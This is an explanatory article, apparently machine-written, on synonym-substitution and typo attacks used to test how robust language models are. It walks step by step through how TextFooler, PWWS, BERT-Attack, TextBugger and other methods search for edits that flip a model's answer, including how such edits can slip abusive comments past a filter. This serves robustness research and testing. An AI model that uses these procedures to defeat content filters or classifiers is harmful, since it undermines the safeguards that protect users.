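# Synonym substitution and typo attacks on large language models: testing robustness and reliance on parametric knowledge

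## What the attacks test and why parametric knowledge comes into it

Synonym substitution attacks and typo attacks are tests of how well a language model copes with small changes in wording or spelling. The tester takes an input that the model handles correctly, alters a few words or letters in a way that should not matter to a human reader, and looks at whether the answer changes. Suppose the model's job is to label film reviews as positive or negative. One short review can then appear in three versions:

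- unaltered: "I highly recommend it"
- with a synonym: "I highly commend it"
- with a typo: "I highly recomend it"

A robust model labels all three versions of the review positive. "Commend" is a little stiff and "recomend" is misspelled, but no reader of either version would think the reviewer disliked the film. The review comes from *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022), which gives "commend" as the replacement that keeps the meaning.

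*Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models* (2023) treats the two abilities separately, calling them synonym-invariance and typo-invariance. A model can be invariant and still wrong, for example if it wrongly labels all three versions negative, so an attack starts from inputs that the model already gets right.

Misspelled input is also common in practice, and it still lowers models' accuracy. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tests 41 models on identifying the purpose of a user's request. Among the 28 models with clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered inputs) above 30%, random typos lowered accuracy more than lowercasing, missing punctuation or swapped neighbouring words. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy, 71.8%, but lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

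### Tokens, perturbations and attacks

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model receives these tokens rather than individual letters, so a small change to the text can make a large change to its input. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which is a single token, and the typo "youneg", which becomes "you" and "neg". Neither is the original token, and "you" is a common word with another meaning. Models often recover from such changes. When Tsuji and colleagues put one typo into dictionary definitions that three Gemma 2 models had matched to the right word, the models still found the word 86% to 95% of the time.

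Unlike a typo, a synonym is usually an ordinary, correctly spelled word, but it may not mean the same thing in that sentence as the word it replaces.

Synonym substitutions and typos are both perturbations, small changes to the input that should preserve its meaning. A random perturbation is made without checking the model's response. An attack tries many candidate changes, keeps the one that pushes the model's response furthest towards a wrong answer, and repeats the search from there. If the search succeeds, the result is an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy and glossary from the US standards agency NIST, defines this as a "modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior". The definition doesn't require the modified text to keep its meaning, whereas Chiang and Lee require this and also want the altered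 sentence to read naturally, contain no new grammatical errors and share most of its words with the original.

Typos found by search lower scores much more than random typos do. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, put four typos into questions from three reasoning benchmarks. Mistral-7B, a small open model, averaged 50.1% on the unaltered questions. Its average fell by 2.6 percentage points with four random typos and by 11.9 with four typos found by search.

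Their search chose both which word to change and how to change it, so the comparison does not show which choice mattered. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) isolates the second choice by picking positions at random and comparing searched replacement tokens with random ones in the same positions. The searched replacements did more harm in all six models. These were small models (four versions of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5, with at most 1.5 billion parameters), and the replacements did not have to be synonyms. Although the experiment is good evidence about what searching adds, it is therefore poor evidence about edits that preserve meaning.

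A test with random typos estimates how much careless typing will lower a model's performance. An attack estimates how much a few edits can lower it when someone searches for the most harmful ones, so it would be a mistake to quote an attack's result as the effect of careless typing.

### Stored knowledge and knowledge in the prompt

Parametric knowledge is what a model has stored in its weights during training, and contextual knowledge is the information in its prompt. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, makes the same distinction and describes retrieval as a way of adding contextual knowledge to a model whose parametric knowledge may be incomplete or out of date.

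In-context learning makes the division easy to see. The user places a few labelled examples, called demonstrations, ahead of the new input, and the model does the task from them with no change to its weights. Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, write this out formally. The prompt P consists of the task instructions, then k demonstrations, each an input x with its label y, and then the test input. The model's answer is the label with the highest probability:

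answer = arg max over labels y of p(y | P; θ)

Parametric knowledge is stored in the model's weights, θ, and contextual knowledge is in the prompt, P. An attack on the test input changes one piece of P but leaves θ unchanged. The model therefore keeps the knowledge it had stored, but the altered prompt can affect whether it uses that knowledge.

Plain in-context learning draws its demonstrations at random from a set of training examples. With retrieved demonstrations, a search tool picks examples for their similarity to the test input. For the film review, these would be other short reviews with their labels. A search tool can also fetch passages of text. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), as Vassilev and colleagues define it, pairs a model with a separate retrieval system that finds information relevant to a question and places it in the prompt.

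A demonstration, such as a labelled review, shows which label goes with similar wording but does not give the label of the new review. A retrieved passage can contain the answer itself, as when a passage about the baseball player Stan Coveleski states his occupation. Yu and colleagues retrieved demonstrations, not passages, so their results apply to RAG only by analogy.

### The claim and its standing

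Yu and colleagues attacked models on six text classification datasets, mostly using LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023. They found that retrieved demonstrations made attacks on the test input somewhat less successful. To explain this, they suggested that synonym substitutions and typos can be viewed as exploiting the model's parametric knowledge, and that retrieved demonstrations add contextual knowledge that makes the prediction less noisy, meaning that it varies less with input changes that should not matter.

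Demonstrations may make a model more robust to these attacks, and the damage may come from the model's reliance on parametric knowledge, but either claim could be true without the other. For instance, demonstrations could help by making it clearer what the labels are for, even if the damage had nothing to do with parametric knowledge.

Yu and colleagues offer all of this as an interpretation of their results. They measured accuracy with and without an attack. In their limitations section, they call the work an early exploration and write that it shows how the attacks can be applied, "but not why". They do not claim to have established that the attacks work through parametric knowledge.

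The scope of "parametric knowledge" is also unclear when the task is to label a review. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) classes questions about a country's capital as parametric knowledge retrieval, because the answer has to come from the weights. It classes sentiment analysis as contextual knowledge understanding, because the information needed is in the text. Three of the six datasets that Yu and colleagues used are sentiment datasets, which under this classification seem poorly suited to detecting a model's failure to use stored facts.

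The claim fits these tasks better if stored knowledge includes what words mean and how people spell them. That seems a fair use of the term, and Tsuji and colleagues also treat typo repair as relying on vocabulary knowledge. But this broader definition makes the claim much weaker, since every answer a language model gives depends on such knowledge.

Defining parametric knowledge by behaviour does not solve the problem. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) defines contextual knowledge as output that the input context entails, and parametric knowledge as all other output. Suppose a model mistakes "recomend" for another word and labels the review negative. The review does not entail that label, so the error counts as parametric knowledge. A tester using this definition would come close to confirming that the model relies on parametric knowledge before running the test.

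### Three explanations of a failure

When a model answers an altered input incorrectly, it may have failed to retrieve knowledge stored in its parameters because the new wording does not prompt its recall as the original did. It may have mistaken the altered word for a different one or failed to recognize it as a word. Or the edit may have changed the input's meaning, so the original answer is no longer correct.

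Questions about people show most clearly that a model can fail to use knowledge it has stored. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked the open model Pythia-12B for the occupation of Stan Coveleski and got "baseball player". When they used a common misspelling, Stan Covaleski, they got "actor". The model had answered correctly under the standard spelling, so the fact was probably in its weights. However, the wrong answer could also be a misreading, if the model took "Covaleski" for the name of another man.

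The model may also never have had the knowledge. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) point out in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that accuracy alone cannot distinguish a fact that a model never stored from one that it stored but cannot recall. Attacking only inputs that the model originally answered correctly removes much of this problem, but not all, because some correct answers may be guesses. In a task with two equally common labels, a model that is guessing is right about half the time, and an edit that changes a correct guess counts as a successful attack.

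Misreading can lead a model to a wrong answer even when the problem doesn't seem to depend on facts about the world. Gan and colleagues give an example of a word problem with a letter missing from "year" and an extra letter in "has". In its written working, the model reversed the relation between this year's novels and last year's, and its final answer was wrong.

The film review also shows how replacing a word with a synonym can change the meaning. WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense, lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend" because recommending can mean urging, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home. Chiang and Lee note that this sense does not fit the review, since "I highly urge it" does not read as a verdict on a film.

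The same thing happens outside constructed examples. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a model graded students' answers after various alterations, and synonym substitution hurt its reliability more than typos did. In some cases where the model marked a correct answer wrong, the substitution had changed the answer's meaning or broken its grammar. If the altered answer no longer made the right point, marking it down was arguably correct.

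These points largely determine the order of work. The tester first alters the text and checks that its meaning is unchanged, because an error caused by a bad synonym could otherwise be counted as a failure of the model. Next, the tester measures how much the attack reduces performance and compares this with the effect of random perturbations. If there is a real failure, the tester then tries to determine whether the model misread the input or had the relevant knowledge and did not use it. Finally, the tester reruns the same altered inputs with retrieved examples or passages in the prompt, to see whether the added context helps and whether it does so for the reason Yu and colleagues proposed.

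## Producing the altered text

A twenty-word review with fifty possible replacements for each word allows 1,000 single substitutions and 475,000 pairs of substitutions. Running the model on every combination would take far too long, so most attacks first find the words with the largest effect on the model's answer and change those.

### The common procedure

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, shows the usual procedure in full. It works on classifiers, models that give a text one label from a fixed set, and it needs a confidence score from the model for each label. The steps are:

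1. Take a text that the model labels correctly and record the model's confidence in that label.
2. Delete each word in turn and record how far the confidence falls.
3. Rank the words by the size of the fall, leaving out function words such as "the" and "when", whose replacement would wreck the grammar.
4. List candidate replacements for the top-ranked word.
5. Discard candidates that fail checks on grammar and meaning.
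6. Put each remaining candidate into the text and run the model. If any candidate changes the label, stop. If none does, keep the one that lowers the confidence most and return to step 4 with the next word.

If the words run out before the label changes, the attack has failed on that text.

The importance of a word w in a text X is the fall measured in step 2:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

Here Y is the correct label and F_Y is the model's confidence in it. Sometimes the deletion alone is enough to change the label to a different one, Z. The formula then also counts the rise in confidence in Z:

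I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)] + [F_Z(X without w) − F_Z(X)]

With only two labels, the extra term never changes the ranking. The two confidences add up to 1, so the term doubles the score of any word whose deletion changes the label, and those words already had the largest falls in confidence. With three or more labels, the term can move a word up the ranking.

In an example with invented numbers, a model labels the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" positive with a confidence of 0.90.

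| Deleted word | Confidence in "positive" | Fall | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.96 (label changes) |
| acting | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| plot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| thin | 0.96 | −0.06 | −0.06 |

"Thin" has a negative score because deleting a criticism makes the model more confident that the review is positive. The attack starts with "superb". Suppose the candidates are "excellent", "magnificent", "wondrous" and "superbly". The grammar check removes "superbly" because it is an adverb. With the other three, the model's confidence is 0.91, 0.86 and 0.63. None of them changes the label from positive, so the attack keeps "wondrous", which gives the lowest confidence, and moves on to "acting".

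The candidates for "acting" are "performance" (0.58), "playing" (0.46) and "behaviour" (0.38). The last two push the confidence below 0.5 and change the label. "Behaviour" lowers the confidence further, but when several candidates change the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. We can suppose that this is "playing", which gives "The plot is thin but the playing is wondrous". The sentence is stilted, but a reader would still take it as praise for the actors.

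This toy attack runs the model once on the original, once for each of the nine deletions and once for each of the six candidates that passed the checks, for a total of 16 runs. Real attacks need more runs, or queries. Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to attack BERT, a language model from 2018, after training it to classify film reviews. On reviews averaging 20 words, TextFooler used 166 queries per review, changed 16.7% of the words and cut accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. On reviews averaging 215 words, it used 1,134 queries per review but changed only 6.1% of the words, cutting accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%.

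Deleting one word at a time can miss words that matter together. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "excellent", the model may stay confident when either word is deleted, so both will rank low in importance even though its answer depends on the pair.

### Where the synonyms come from

Attacks differ most in how they generate candidate replacements. The four main sources are a synonym dictionary, word embeddings that measure similarity, a masked language model that fills in missing words, and a language model prompted to rewrite the text.

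Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) use the dictionary WordNet in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. Their attack, PWWS, first finds the most damaging WordNet synonym for every word in the original text. It then decides the order of replacement by multiplying two quantities:

score(w) = weight(w) × fall in confidence caused by the best synonym for w

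The weight depends on how much the confidence falls when an "unknown word" marker replaces w. The softmax function turns these falls into positive weights that add up to 1. The attack then makes the replacements in order of score until the label changes. PWWS considers how much the synonyms lower the confidence when it sets this order, whereas TextFooler would start with an important word even if none of its synonyms lowered the confidence.

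WordNet's advantage is that each candidate shares at least one sense with the original word, though that sense may be the wrong one for the sentence, as with "urge" for "recommend". PWWS skips words that have no synonyms in WordNet. It also swaps names of people, places and organisations for other names of the same type, which are not synonyms. TextAttack, a widely used toolkit of ready-made attacks, leaves these name swaps out of its version of PWWS, according to its *Attack Recipes API* documentation, so two published PWWS scores may come from different attacks.

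Ren and colleagues also compared PWWS with simpler attacks, which helps separate the effect of choosing which words to replace from the effect of choosing their replacements. One of their classifiers had a clean accuracy of 86.55% on film reviews. Picking synonyms at random reduced this to 45.36%. Going through the text from left to right and using the most damaging synonym for each word reduced it to 10.00%, and PWWS, which also chose the order, reduced it to 5.50%. Most of the damage beyond that of random synonyms therefore came from choosing the replacement. Choosing the order mainly reduced the number of edits, as PWWS replaced 3.81% of the words and the left-to-right attack replaced 15.06%.

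TextFooler finds candidate replacements in a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Words with similar uses can still have opposite meanings. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) warns that in some embeddings "better" is the nearest neighbour of "worst", a swap that would reverse a review's verdict. For TextFooler, Jin and colleagues use an embedding adjusted for finding synonyms and take up to 50 neighbours of each word with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

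The attack then filters the candidates, first keeping only those with the same part of speech as the original word. For the second filter, a program called the Universal Sentence Encoder turns whole sentences into lists of numbers, and the attack rejects a candidate if the altered sentence scores too low on similarity. According to the paper's main text, this filter compares the altered sentence with the original, but the printed algorithm compares it with the previous altered version. Under the algorithm's rule, a sentence could drift far from its original meaning in small steps that each pass the filter.

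An embedding can supply many candidates for almost any common word, and the tester can widen or narrow the list by changing the thresholds. But the list for a word is the same in every sentence, so the filters have to remove candidates that don't fit the sentence.

BERT-Attack produces its list of substitutes from the sentence itself, using a masked language model, which is trained to fill in hidden words. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) explain in *BERT-ATTACK* that they leave the original word visible to help preserve the meaning. If they hid "cat" in "I like the cat", the model might well suggest "dog", which is just as fluent. When "cat" is visible, the suggestions tend to stay closer to the original meaning. The method still needs a list of antonyms for sentiment tasks, because the model does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms.

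Replacement words that fit the sentence let an attack succeed with fewer changes. On Yelp reviews, BERT-Attack lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.6% to 5.1% by changing 4.1% of the words, while TextFooler lowered it to 6.6% by changing 12.8%. But in a task about whether one sentence follows from another, TextFooler lowered accuracy more when the attacks altered the second sentence, to 4.0% compared with 7.4% for BERT-Attack.

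BERT-Attack runs the masked model only once per text to generate its suggestions, which Li and colleagues present as a strength. The TextAttack version is nevertheless "super slow" according to its documentation, which recommends using fewer candidates. Rare words may be part of the reason, because the masked model splits them into pieces and the attack goes through every combination of suggestions for the pieces. With TextAttack's setting of 48 candidates per piece, a three-piece word has 110,592 combinations.

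A tester can also tell a language model to replace words with synonyms and keep the meaning. The rewriting model can take the whole sentence into account, and the tester needs no dictionary or embedding. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) tried such a method in *Confidence Elicitation*, allowing up to twenty attempts per text. Against Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, it had an attack success rate of 2.22% on short film reviews and 0.33% on news articles. The successful film-review rewrites were more predictable to GPT-2, a rough sign of fluency, than the successful texts from three other attacks, but only about ten rewrites were in this group. The method probably succeeds so rarely because nothing steers it towards synonyms that change the target model's label. The tester checks the label after each rewrite, but the next attempt does not build on the last.

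Any of these sources can supply a synonym that doesn't fit the sentence, so the tester has to check the altered texts.

### Making typos

Typos need no dictionary, but the tester still has to decide which errors count. TextBugger tries five edits on each important word. Li and colleagues illustrate them with "foolish":

| TextBugger edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Insert a space | f oolish |
| Delete a letter | folish |
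| Swap two neighbouring letters | fooilsh |
| Replace a character with a look-alike or a neighbouring key | fo0lish |
| Replace the whole word with a neighbour in an embedding | silly |

The attack keeps whichever edit lowers the model's confidence most. When only confidence scores are available, it ranks sentences first and then the words within them, which saves queries on long texts.

On two sets of film reviews, randomly changing 10% of the words succeeded on 0.8% to 2.7% of texts, depending on the classifier. TextBugger, which searches for effective changes, succeeded on 80.2% to 95.2%, usually with fewer changes.

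Li and colleagues designed the misspellings for classifiers with a fixed list of known words. These classifiers treated any word missing from the list as unknown, so a misspelling removed the information the word carried. Large language models instead split an unfamiliar string into smaller tokens, as in the earlier example of "youneg". TextBugger can still make them fail, but its success against the older classifiers is weak evidence of how often or why this happens.

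The last edit in the table is a synonym substitution, so a TextBugger score reflects both typos and synonyms. In the original experiments, the attack chose whole-word swaps less often than most of the other edits, but the mix may differ for a language model. TextAttack's implementation of TextBugger also combines a word swap with the character edits.

Yu and colleagues ran TextBugger through TextAttack. They call it a typo-based attack in their main text but describe it in their appendix as replacing important words with nearby words from an embedding. Their TextBugger results therefore can't show how much of the damage came from typos. A tester could measure that by removing the word swap from TextBugger and running it as a separate attack.

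Testers also have to decide whether to run the altered text through a spelling checker. Li and colleagues ran their altered film reviews through a commercial checker and then attacked Amazon's sentiment service again. TextBugger's success rate fell from 100% to 20.8%. If the product under test corrects spelling before the text reaches the model, a test that skips this step will exaggerate the risk. The checker corrected fewer than 10% of the whole-word swaps, so it offers little protection against synonym attacks.

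The simplest way to produce ordinary typing errors is to replace a random letter with one from a neighbouring key, turning "recommend" into "recommemd". This doesn't require running the model. TextAttack includes an attack that combines such errors with swapped, missing and extra letters and, by default, alters only one word. The attack chooses its edits by search, but they can also be applied at random.

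### The Adversarial Typo Attack

Gan and colleagues designed their Adversarial Typo Attack to use errors that people plausibly make at a keyboard: hitting a neighbouring key, doubling or omitting a letter, or adding extra spaces. The attack differs from the common procedure because the models it targets write out their reasoning instead of choosing from a short list of labels.

The attack does not measure confidence in the correct answer. It looks for typos that make the model more likely to reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." For an altered question Q and this target reply T, the search tries to minimise the loss

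L = −log p(T | Q)

which gets smaller as the reply becomes more likely. Each round has three steps:

1. Use gradients to find the words with the most influence on the loss. A gradient measures how much the loss would change if the model's input changed very slightly.
2. Make a batch of altered questions, each with one random typo in one of those words.
3. Compute the loss for every question in the batch, keep the question with the lowest loss and start the next round from it.

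The attack stops after a set number of edits, whether or not the answer has changed. Because it is designed to cause a refusal, any wrong answers are a side effect. A search designed to cause wrong answers might produce more of them with the same number of typos.

One edit lowered the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 43.7% to 38.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and eight edits lowered it to 19.2%. Gan and colleagues then collected the altered questions into a benchmark, R2ATA, so that others could test models without running the search. Four edits per question lowered the accuracy of Vicuna-33B, a larger open model, from 38.2% to 26.4% on GSM8K, while four random typos lowered it only to 37.4%.

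These results are from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. Even then, the effect varied widely between models. On samples of 100 GSM8K questions, four edits lowered ChatGPT's accuracy from 72% to 62% and GPT-4's from 88% to 84%. Gan and colleagues attribute GPT-4's small drop to human-like comprehension.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 was robust only to typos chosen for Mistral-7B, not to typos in general. Gan and colleagues searched for the typos on Mistral-7B, then reused them on Vicuna-33B, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Edits found on one model often do less harm to another. When Li and colleagues used TextBugger to alter film reviews for a simple classifier, the altered reviews succeeded 95.2% of the time against that classifier, but only 14.5% to 24.8% of the time against other models and services. A low score on R2ATA therefore shows a weakness, but a high score doesn't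 show that a model would withstand typos found by searching on that model.

Extra spaces were the most common edit in the R2ATA benchmark. They leave every word correctly spelled, so part of the measured drop in performance may be unrelated to recognising misspelled words.

### What access each method needs

The choice of attack often depends on the tester's access to the model. Some attacks use gradients, which can't be computed without the weights, so they are possible only with open models or inside the company that built the model. Other attacks use the probability of each label, which only some services provide. With many commercial models, the tester receives only the generated text.

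| Method | Access needed | What guides the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Typo Attack; one version of TextBugger | Gradients | Influence on the loss or label score, then trial edits |
| TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack; the other version of TextBugger | Probabilities | Fall in confidence |
| Confidence elicitation | Answer alone | Confidence stated in words |
| SSPAttack and TextHoaxer | Answer alone | Whether the label has changed |
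| Language model told to rewrite | Answer alone | Nothing between attempts |
| Random perturbation; ready-made sets such as R2ATA | Answer alone, for scoring | Nothing from the tested model |

Papers define "black-box" differently, so the term doesn't reliably indicate what information an attack uses. Jin and colleagues apply it to TextFooler because the attacker can't look inside the model. Formento and colleagues would call the same attack grey-box because it uses the model's probabilities, and they reserve "black-box" for attacks that use only the model's answer.

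Attacking a model is difficult when the attacker sees only its answer, because most edits leave the label unchanged and the attacker can't tell a harmless edit from one that nearly worked. Two earlier attacks, SSPAttack and TextHoaxer, first replace many words at once until the label changes, then restore original words or choose better substitutes while keeping the label wrong. This usually takes many queries.

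The confidence-elicitation attack gets round the problem by asking the model how sure it is. For each version of a text, Formento and colleagues send two prompts. The first requests several guesses at the label, 20 in the case of film reviews. The second requests a confidence for each guess, from "Highest" to "Lowest", which they convert to points from 5 to 1. The points for each label, together with some small constants, give an estimated probability:

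estimated probability of a label = points for that label / points for all labels

Suppose the model gives four guesses: positive with high confidence (4 points), positive with medium (3), positive with low (2) and negative with low (2). Leaving out the constants, the estimated probability of "positive" is 9/11, or about 0.82. If a synonym lowers this estimate, the attack keeps the synonym and moves to another word. It chooses up to five words at random instead of ranking them by importance, and takes synonyms from the same adjusted embedding as TextFooler.

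Formento and colleagues give the example of a film review that calls the film "a refreshingly serious look at young women". The model initially estimates a 0.13 probability that the review is negative. Replacing "refreshingly" with "blithely" raises this to 0.33. Then replacing "look" with "heed" raises it to 0.78, and the model labels the review negative. An attacker who received only labels would have seen no change after the first replacement. The example also shows that substitution can harm the quality of the text, since "a blithely serious heed at young women" is barely English.

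On Llama-3-8B, the attack succeeded against 19.73% of the film reviews the model had labelled correctly, compared with 9.73% for SSPAttack and 8.43% for TextHoaxer. When it succeeded, it took about 26 queries on average, against 83 for SSPAttack and 171 for TextHoaxer. It also had the highest success rate on the other two datasets and in all three tests on Mistral-7B.

The highest success rate, 45.67%, came from Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. This figure calls for some caution because the model's accuracy on the unaltered questions was only about 60%, so many of its correct answers may have been guesses. Its stated confidence was also much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on StrategyQA than on film reviews. The attack can use confidence that is only roughly accurate, but the success rate doesn't show how many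 well-founded answers it changed.

A model may also answer the same prompt differently on different runs, which complicates attacks that rely on generated text. Formento and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, close to zero. Testers who can't do this should also run the unaltered text several times. Otherwise they may blame a synonym for a change that would have happened anyway.

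### Choosing between random and searched changes

Random perturbations estimate everyday reliability and searched ones estimate the worst case, so the choice depends on who will write the inputs. A company that wants to know how well a support chatbot works for hurried customers should test it with random typos of the kinds people make, at a realistic rate. A company that filters abusive comments should also search for changes that defeat the filter, because some users will keep rewriting a comment until it gets through.

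An attack's success rate depends partly on the number of attempts. Suppose one random typo changes a model's answer 2% of the time. Someone who makes 50 independent attempts on the same text, each with one random typo, has a 64% chance of changing the answer at least once (1 − 0.98^50). The increase comes entirely from repeated attempts, since the typos are random and the model's ability to read them is unchanged. A tester should therefore report the number of attempts per text along with the number of words changed.

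A paper may also call an attack "random" when only the choice of synonyms is random. Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with an attack that picks synonyms at random but continues until the predicted label changes. For one classifier on film reviews, this attack replaced 22.01% of the words and accuracy fell to 45.36%. That result doesn't estimate the effect of a few random synonyms, because the attack uses the model's response to decide when to stop. To estimate that effect, the tester should fix the number of changes in advance, draw several random versions of each text and average the results.

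Random typos resemble everyday writing more closely than random synonyms do, because people hit wrong keys by accident but choose words to fit the sentence. Substituting random synonyms from WordNet can therefore make a model look less reliable than it would be with real users. Synonyms that a person has approved for the sentence give a fairer estimate.

A search finds only the worst case within its own limits. Formento and colleagues' attack succeeded more often when it could change more words or try more synonyms for each. When one attack fails, a different one might still succeed, so an attack's success rate is only a lower bound on how often a few edits could change the model's answer.

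## Checking that the meaning survives

A changed answer counts against the model only if the right answer has stayed the same. Three examples in Yu and colleagues' appendix show how hard this can be to judge. They come from RTE, a dataset in which the model reads a short passage and decides whether a statement about it is true. In each example, the attack altered the statement and the model changed its answer.

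| Attack | Original statement | Altered statement | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | maglev is commercially used | maglev is commercially utilize | false, then true |
| TextFooler | the supreme court decided that only judges can impose the death sentence | the high court decision that only magistrates can impose the death condemnation | false, then true |
| BERT-Attack | the mining industry uses a method known as heap leaching | the mining industry uses a method known as heap leachmanufacturing | true, then false |

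"Commercially utilize" is bad grammar, but the claim is still clear, so the model made a real error. In the TextFooler example, the passage reports a ruling that juries, not judges, must impose death sentences. The altered statement refers to magistrates, who are usually junior judges, so it makes a slightly different claim, though "false" still looks like the right answer. In the BERT-Attack example, the right answer has arguably changed, because the passage describes "heap leach" mining and there is no method called "heap leachmanufacturing".

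All three examples fail Chiang and Lee's conditions for a valid adversarial example, which include natural wording and no new grammatical errors. Those conditions are too strict for some purposes. A scam email has to look natural to fool its reader, but a model that misjudges "maglev is commercially utilize" is wrong even if the sentence is clumsy. To count errors, the tester mainly needs to know that the right answer is unchanged, though attributing those errors to wording also requires knowing that the meaning is unchanged.

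### How many replacements are synonyms

Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a BERT classifier that sorts news stories from the AG-News dataset into four topics. The attacks replaced 26,600 words. For each replaced word, they used a program to identify its sense in the original sentence, then looked up WordNet's synonyms for that sense. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4% were synonyms in a different sense. Another 3.8% were other forms of the same word. A second count in their appendix gives 16.2% and 73.2% for the two kinds of synonym.

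The errors arise because WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, and PWWS pools the lists. For example, the candidates to replace "recommend" in "I highly recommend it" include "urge" as well as "commend", the only one that fits. In the news stories, PWWS changed "Around the world" to "Around the cosmos", and changed a scientist's analysis of a poisoned politician's blood to an analysis of his lineage.

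The 20.2% figure is rough. Programs often misidentify word senses, and WordNet divides senses so finely that a synonym listed under the wrong sense sometimes fits anyway. A synonym with the right sense can also sound wrong next to the surrounding words, as Chiang and Lee acknowledge.

Embeddings and masked language models did worse. Chiang and Lee took words that TextFooler had replaced in AG-News stories and used three methods to generate lists of 30 candidate replacements for each word. The table shows the average makeup of these lists.

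| Source of candidates | Right-sense synonyms | Wrong-sense synonyms | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted word embedding | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

For "team", in a story about a private spaceflight team, the embedding's candidates included "squad" but also "equipments", "appliance" and "pcs". Chiang and Lee did not ask people to rate the words in the last column, and some may be usable in context. But a list of 30 candidates contains, on average, fewer than one synonym in the right sense, so preserving the meaning depends almost entirely on the attack's filters.

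### Why the filters miss bad replacements

The filters don't reliably preserve meaning. Of the words TextFooler substituted in successful attacks on the BERT news classifier, 0.8% were synonyms that matched the original word's sense and 90.9% were classed as "anything else".

One common filter rejects a replacement whose embedding is too far from that of the original word. Chiang and Lee measured how well such a cut-off separates synonyms that match the word's sense in the sentence from other replacements, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.980 against antonyms and 0.900 against random common words, but only 0.627 against synonyms for a different sense of the word. Against other forms of the same word it scored 0.433, which is worse than guessing, because "recommends" tends to be closer to "recommend" than a true synonym is. A stricter cut-off therefore removes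 good synonyms while keeping ungrammatical forms of the original word.

Filters that compare whole sentences have a different problem, because their scores can stay high even when the replaced words change the meaning. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in a news story with random common words, the average similarity score stayed at roughly 0.80 or higher. Many attacks accept anything above about 0.85, and some use a lower threshold. Replacing words with their opposites lowered the score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. The sentence encoders behind these scores give similar results for any two sentences that share most of their words, and their developers mostly did not train them to tell such sentences apart.

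Grammar checkers also miss errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool, an open-source checker, found no mistakes, and put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per item. A stricter version of TextFooler, which uses LanguageTool and high similarity cut-offs, still changed "Recall Vote" to "Recall Voted" and "world oil market" to "world oil marketed".

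An attack searches until it finds a text that passes the filters and makes the model err. Its successes are therefore likely to include more texts that the filters wrongly accepted than a random sample of candidates would. A tester who checks a filter on random replacements will probably overestimate how well it works on attacks.

The way a filter is programmed can matter as much as its threshold. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, found that TextFooler's sentence filter in practice compared each new version of a text with the previous version, which is a looser test than comparing it with the original. The attack succeeded on 85.0% of AG-News stories with this filter and on 88.8% with no filter. Comparing every version with the original, at the same threshold, cut the success rate to 25.0%.

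### What people make of the altered texts

Hauser and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to judge word replacements made by four attacks on BERT. For each attack, the workers saw 100 replacements, each in a short piece of the surrounding text with the changed word highlighted. They rated how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

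| Attack | Average rating | Replacements rated above 5 ("somewhat agree") |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE, another attack that uses BERT | 1.85 | 3% |

Most attacks replace several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as valid only if every replacement was acceptable. They estimated the share of valid attacks as

share valid = Σ p(i) × qⁱ

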